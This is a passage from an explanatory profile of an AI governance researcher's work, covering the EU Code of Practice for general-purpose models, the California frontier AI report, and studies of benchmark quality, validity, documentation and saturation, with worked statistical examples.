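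The most general objection to Reuel's approach is that technical tools cannot settle political questions. Reuel and her co-authors largely agree. They write in the paper that solving every problem on their list would not "solve" AI governance, and that many problems need mainly non-technical answers, such as giving affected countries a voice in international decisions. Some of the tools could also be abused. For example, hardware that reveals secret training runs could be used to spy on legitimate users of the same chips. The authors therefore take no position on which policies are desirable, and claim only that progress on the technical problems would make governance more robust overall.

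That answer is reasonable, but a policy becomes more attractive once a tool makes it easy to enforce. Researchers who choose which tools to build therefore also influence which policies governments adopt, even if the catalogue is neutral.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act states these duties only briefly. Reuel got the chance to turn them into concrete requirements when the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice.

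Independent experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and internal risk management and governance. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the internal risk management and governance group, with Reuel and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *Open Problems*, as vice-chairs. KIRA's Daniel Privitera was a vice-chair of the technical risk mitigation group. Reuel has said that she co-wrote the second draft, which appeared in December 2024, and she asked for comments on its section about internal governance.

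That section dealt with how a company organises itself to control risk. The drafts had separate commitments on outside assessment, incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns, and responsibility for systemic risk. The third draft, from March 2025, required independent assessment before a model's release unless the model was comparable to one already shown to be safe.

The final text of 10 July 2025 is shorter, with ten safety and security commitments instead of sixteen. Companies must assign four tasks: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that the system functions. They must also provide enough staff and money. Protection against retaliation is now part of a "healthy risk culture" rather than a separate commitment. Companies must still arrange outside evaluation, but can go without it if a proper search finds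 no qualified evaluator. This exception reflects the shortage of auditors that Reuel had described in 2024. Companies must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Much of this resembles the ethics board paper, which discusses board-level risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit and whistleblowers. But these ideas are common in corporate risk management, and the public drafts do not show who wrote which clause.

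Industry and civil society criticised the code for opposite reasons. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Before the final text appeared, more than forty European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Civil society groups complained that model providers had privileged access to the drafting and that the third draft let providers choose whether to consider the risk of discrimination. The Future Society, a non-profit, objected that the AI Office would receive important safety information too late to act on it before a model's release.

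OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds every provider, so a company that does not sign has to show compliance another way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

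### California, auditing and legal alignment

Reuel also co-wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it after vetoing a bill on the safety of advanced models. Much like the EU code, it recommends more transparency from developers, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

Two papers from January 2026, each with many authors including Reuel, continue these themes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is about how outsiders can rigorously assess safety and security practices at leading AI companies, work that too few organisations were qualified to do, according to the position paper. Authorship required a substantial contribution to the writing, research or review of at least one section, so the author list does not show how much Reuel contributed.

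*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is about designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. The law would help specify how a system should behave, and technical methods would steer it to do so. For instance, an AI agent that negotiates contracts might have to obey the same ban on fraud as a human negotiator. The authors want legal alignment to complement other approaches to safe AI. Legal alignment goes beyond technical AI governance as *Open Problems* defines it, because it changes the system's behaviour as well as the means of supervising it.

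## Research on the quality of AI benchmarks

The Code of Practice and the proposals for auditing both depend on reliable tests of AI models, and much of Reuel's research since 2024 examines whether benchmarks are reliable. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, she said that benchmark scores matter outside research because developers use them to steer training and customers use them to decide which models to try. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also names benchmarks as a way to judge whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk. But under the same article, any model above the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk, so a model can be classified on computing power alone.

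### BetterBench

Reuel wanted to build a benchmark but found almost no guidance beyond a single blog post. So she, Hardy and colleagues drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 existing ones against them in *BetterBench* (2024).

The criteria came from the literature, including work on benchmarks in bioinformatics and transistor hardware, and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The team kept a criterion only if a benchmark's makers could control it and the team and interviewees agreed it was desirable. For example, they left out whether a benchmark is broad or specialised, because which is better depends on the benchmark's purpose.

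The criteria cover the life cycle of a benchmark from design to maintenance. The fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because nobody can assess how well the makers will retire a benchmark that is still in use.

| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers explain how the tested ability translates into tasks | 10.8 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
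| Documentation | The makers describe the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users can reach a contact person | 9.6 |

A benchmark earns 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for only acknowledging it and 0 for ignoring it. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the final score. They regard an average of 10 as reasonably good.

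The design score stands alone, while the other three stages form a usability score:

*S* = (*n*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + *n*ₔ*s*ₔ + *n*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ₔ + *n*ₘ)

Here *s* is the average score for implementation, documentation or maintenance, and *n* is the number of criteria that apply in that category. Suppose a benchmark averages 5 on ten implementation criteria, 10 on twelve documentation criteria and 15 on three maintenance criteria. Its usability score is (50 + 120 + 45) / 25 = 8.6. Perfect maintenance does little to offset weak implementation here because it covers only three criteria. The 24 benchmarks averaged 8.7.

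Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and four more had scripts for only part of the results. Fourteen neither tested the same model several times nor reported the statistical significance or uncertainty of their results. Without this information, users cannot tell a real difference from noise. If a model scores 79, 80 and 84 on three runs, another model's single score of 83 doesn't show which is better. In her talk, Reuel said that "almost all" benchmarks fail to separate signal from noise, but "most" would describe 14 out of 24 more accurately.

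MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering many subjects, received the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

The scoring system is fairly crude. Within a stage, every criterion has the same weight, so comments in the code count as much as an account of the benchmark's limitations. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could gain points by meeting the easiest criteria, but argue that even this would improve the benchmark. It would make the benchmark more usable, but would not necessarily improve what it measures.

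### How practitioners use the scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy.

All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough. In research, it often was, and one interviewee said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. In product development, a bad score could rule out a model, but a good one rarely justified releasing it. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. An engineer compared the scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

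Many interviewees had therefore built their own tests or asked people to try the models. A researcher in medical AI had found that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to the clinic.

These findings weaken the case that benchmarks mislead businesses, since the practitioners were already wary of them. But the sample was small and mostly male, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own networks. Two of the three policy participants were research scientists, so the study offers little evidence about how much policymakers without technical training trust benchmark scores.

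### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the claims people base on a benchmark rather than on the benchmark itself, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how to test people's abilities and traits.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the paper, breaks the method into three steps. The first is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim explicitly, and the third is to check whether the evidence supports it. For example, a high score in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but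 gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent.

The third step involves several kinds of validity. The table shows how four of them apply to the claim that a high GPQA score demonstrates graduate-level general reasoning.

| Validity | Question | Evidence the claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Questions that require many kinds of reasoning |
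| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard? | Comparison with established tests of reasoning |
| Construct | Does the test measure the ability itself, rather than something like skill at taking tests? | Signs that GPQA and general reasoning draw on the same ability |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Success outside science, for example on logic puzzles |

The brief adds consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a score, such as a systematic disadvantage for certain groups.

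Reuel used GPQA as her main example in the December 2025 talk. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.5 and offered a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel pointed out that the benchmark consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Readers could draw very different conclusions from the same score, such as that Claude can write a research paper or that it can help with school homework.

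Salaudeen and colleagues judge that GPQA largely supports the narrow claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. A claim about specialised science in general would need evidence from other subjects, such as medicine and engineering, and from open-ended questions. They consider the claim about general reasoning largely unsupported. They call these ratings subjective, so other experts could reasonably rate the claims differently.

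Reuel went further in the talk and said that GPQA does not necessarily test any form of reasoning, which is debatable. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the benchmark's hardest questions as demanding deep, multi-step scientific reasoning. Skilled non-experts got only 34% of the full set right despite spending more than half an hour online on average, and random guessing gives 25%. A model may still have memorised facts that these people could not find, but 87% is an impressive result. The problem is mainly that the label is too broad.

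The score also has a margin of error, because the questions are only a sample of those that the makers could have asked. If the questions are independent, and a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a score of 87% on 448 questions, this gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. But Anthropic's figure probably refers to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that has become a standard test for frontier models. The margin is then 4.7 points, which gives a range from about 82% to 92%. Another model that scored 90% might be no better, although comparing the two models question by question could narrow the uncertainty.

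The choice of subset also affects comparisons with people. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set, but Diamond contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly. Comparing a model's Diamond score with that 65% would therefore exaggerate its lead.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) cites an experiment in which GPQA results were also noisy across ten runs under the same conditions. More questions and more runs would make the score more precise, but it still would not support the claim, because questions in three sciences reveal little about legal reasoning.

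The framework helps people ask the right questions but has no rule for combining the answers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which examines studies of whether AI systems could escape human control, takes content, construct and external validity from the framework, but had to add its own rule that a claim counts as speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any one of them.

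### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can check a claim in this way only if they know how the test was done. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every report should explain who the evaluators were, how they were selected and paid, what access and resources they had, what they tested and how, and who reviewed their work. They say it should also give the evaluators' assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limitations of the test.

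They rated 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on each of these nine points, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored lowest on the selection and payment of evaluators (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35). The ratings measure openness rather than quality, so a report could get full marks on outside review by disclosing that there had been none and justifying this.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual results and automates most of the work. The software collects published scores, recognises different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. It gives policymakers a plain-language summary and researchers the technical details. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

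To repeat a test, a researcher needs at least the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum answer length. Repeating a test of an AI agent requires a few more settings. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. The team had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be available in documents that the database does not use, so the figures describe only what a reader can easily find.

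Independent checks were also rare, as only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. These differences do not necessarily reflect mistakes, because the threshold ignores sampling error, and a five-point gap on a test as small as GPQA Diamond could be due to chance.

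No benchmark in the collection had a link to a plan registered before the test. Such a plan would make it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Reuel co-authored a protocol for registering evaluations in advance.

### How benchmarks wear out

A well-documented benchmark can still lose its value, for instance when developers train their models on its questions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025), which Reuel co-authored, treats this as one of many risks to people who rely on the scores. The paper introduces BenchRisk, a list of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures, and applies it to 26 benchmarks.

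BenchRisk calculates a risk as severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points by reducing it. For example, the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points. The numbers are expert estimates, and five reviewers who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately.

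Most benchmarks did badly on longevity, which includes protection against this kind of misuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPQA scored 5 and MMLU 11. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that keeps its evaluation method private, scored 75, but some of BenchRisk's authors had also helped create AILuminate.

It is less clear that secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores approach its ceiling. They compared the top model's score *s*₁ with the fifth model's score *s*₅ on 60 text benchmarks and calculated an index:

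*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / (standard error of the difference)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the expected noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team classes as high saturation.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the noise. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the actual number, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test with 400 questions, the formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions and gives a high index of 0.86. With all 400 questions, the index would be only 0.05. When the researchers checked the effect of using the actual number, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is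 therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated. The index also does not measure whether scores are near the ceiling, so it can be high when all the leading models do equally badly.

Age and test size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The link with size partly follows from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

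Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but there were only four, far too few to show that hiding the questions does not help. McGregor and colleagues had found that a private benchmark resisted saturation better, but they compared only seven benchmarks and drew no firm conclusion.

### How far the criticism reaches

In her talk, Reuel called the field's evaluation tools "broken", but said researchers know how to make progress on fixing them. Her own work largely supports the view that imperfect benchmarks still track real progress. Several people interviewed by Hardy and colleagues credited benchmarks with driving AI forward, and one academic said the job would be impossible without them. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that methods that did better on benchmarks such as ImageNet, an image recognition test, also tended to produce better models for other tasks. Saturation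 on a valid test may also mean that models have mastered the task.

Calling AI benchmarks "broken" is too strong when they are used to compare models over several years, because the gains are often much larger than the noise. The word is fairer when they are used to compare rival models with similar scores, especially if the developers used different settings or didn't report them. It fits best when somebody uses a score to argue that a model is safe or ready for a particular job.

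Another reply to Reuel's proposal is that a good checklist score does not establish that a benchmark is valid. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left construct validity out of their assessment, since judging it takes experts in the subject. GPQA, for example, scored twice as high as MMLU in BetterBench, yet Reuel chose it to illustrate how a benchmark can mislead.

BenchRisk, by contrast, gave GPQA and MMLU similar average scores, 43 and 40 out of 100. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two systems' scores. BetterBench rewards benchmark makers for publishing their test data, which lets outsiders check the results, while BenchRisk rewards them for keeping it private. BetterBench suggests that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance. Such a rule would probably lead to better-documented tests, but a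 developer could satisfy it with a test that measures the wrong thing.

Reuel said in the talk that benchmark creators had widely adopted the checklist, but she gave no figures. Six months later, *Evaluation Cards*, with Reuel as first author, noted that documentation evaluators must fill in by hand has historically not been widely used. That remark is about such documentation in general, so it does not disprove her claim, but it is a reason for caution. BenchRisk took many of its benchmarks from BetterBench's list, and Staufer and colleagues refer readers to BetterBench's criteria, but Reuel co-wrote both papers. Completed checklists from benchmark teams with no connection to her would be much stronger evidence of adoption.
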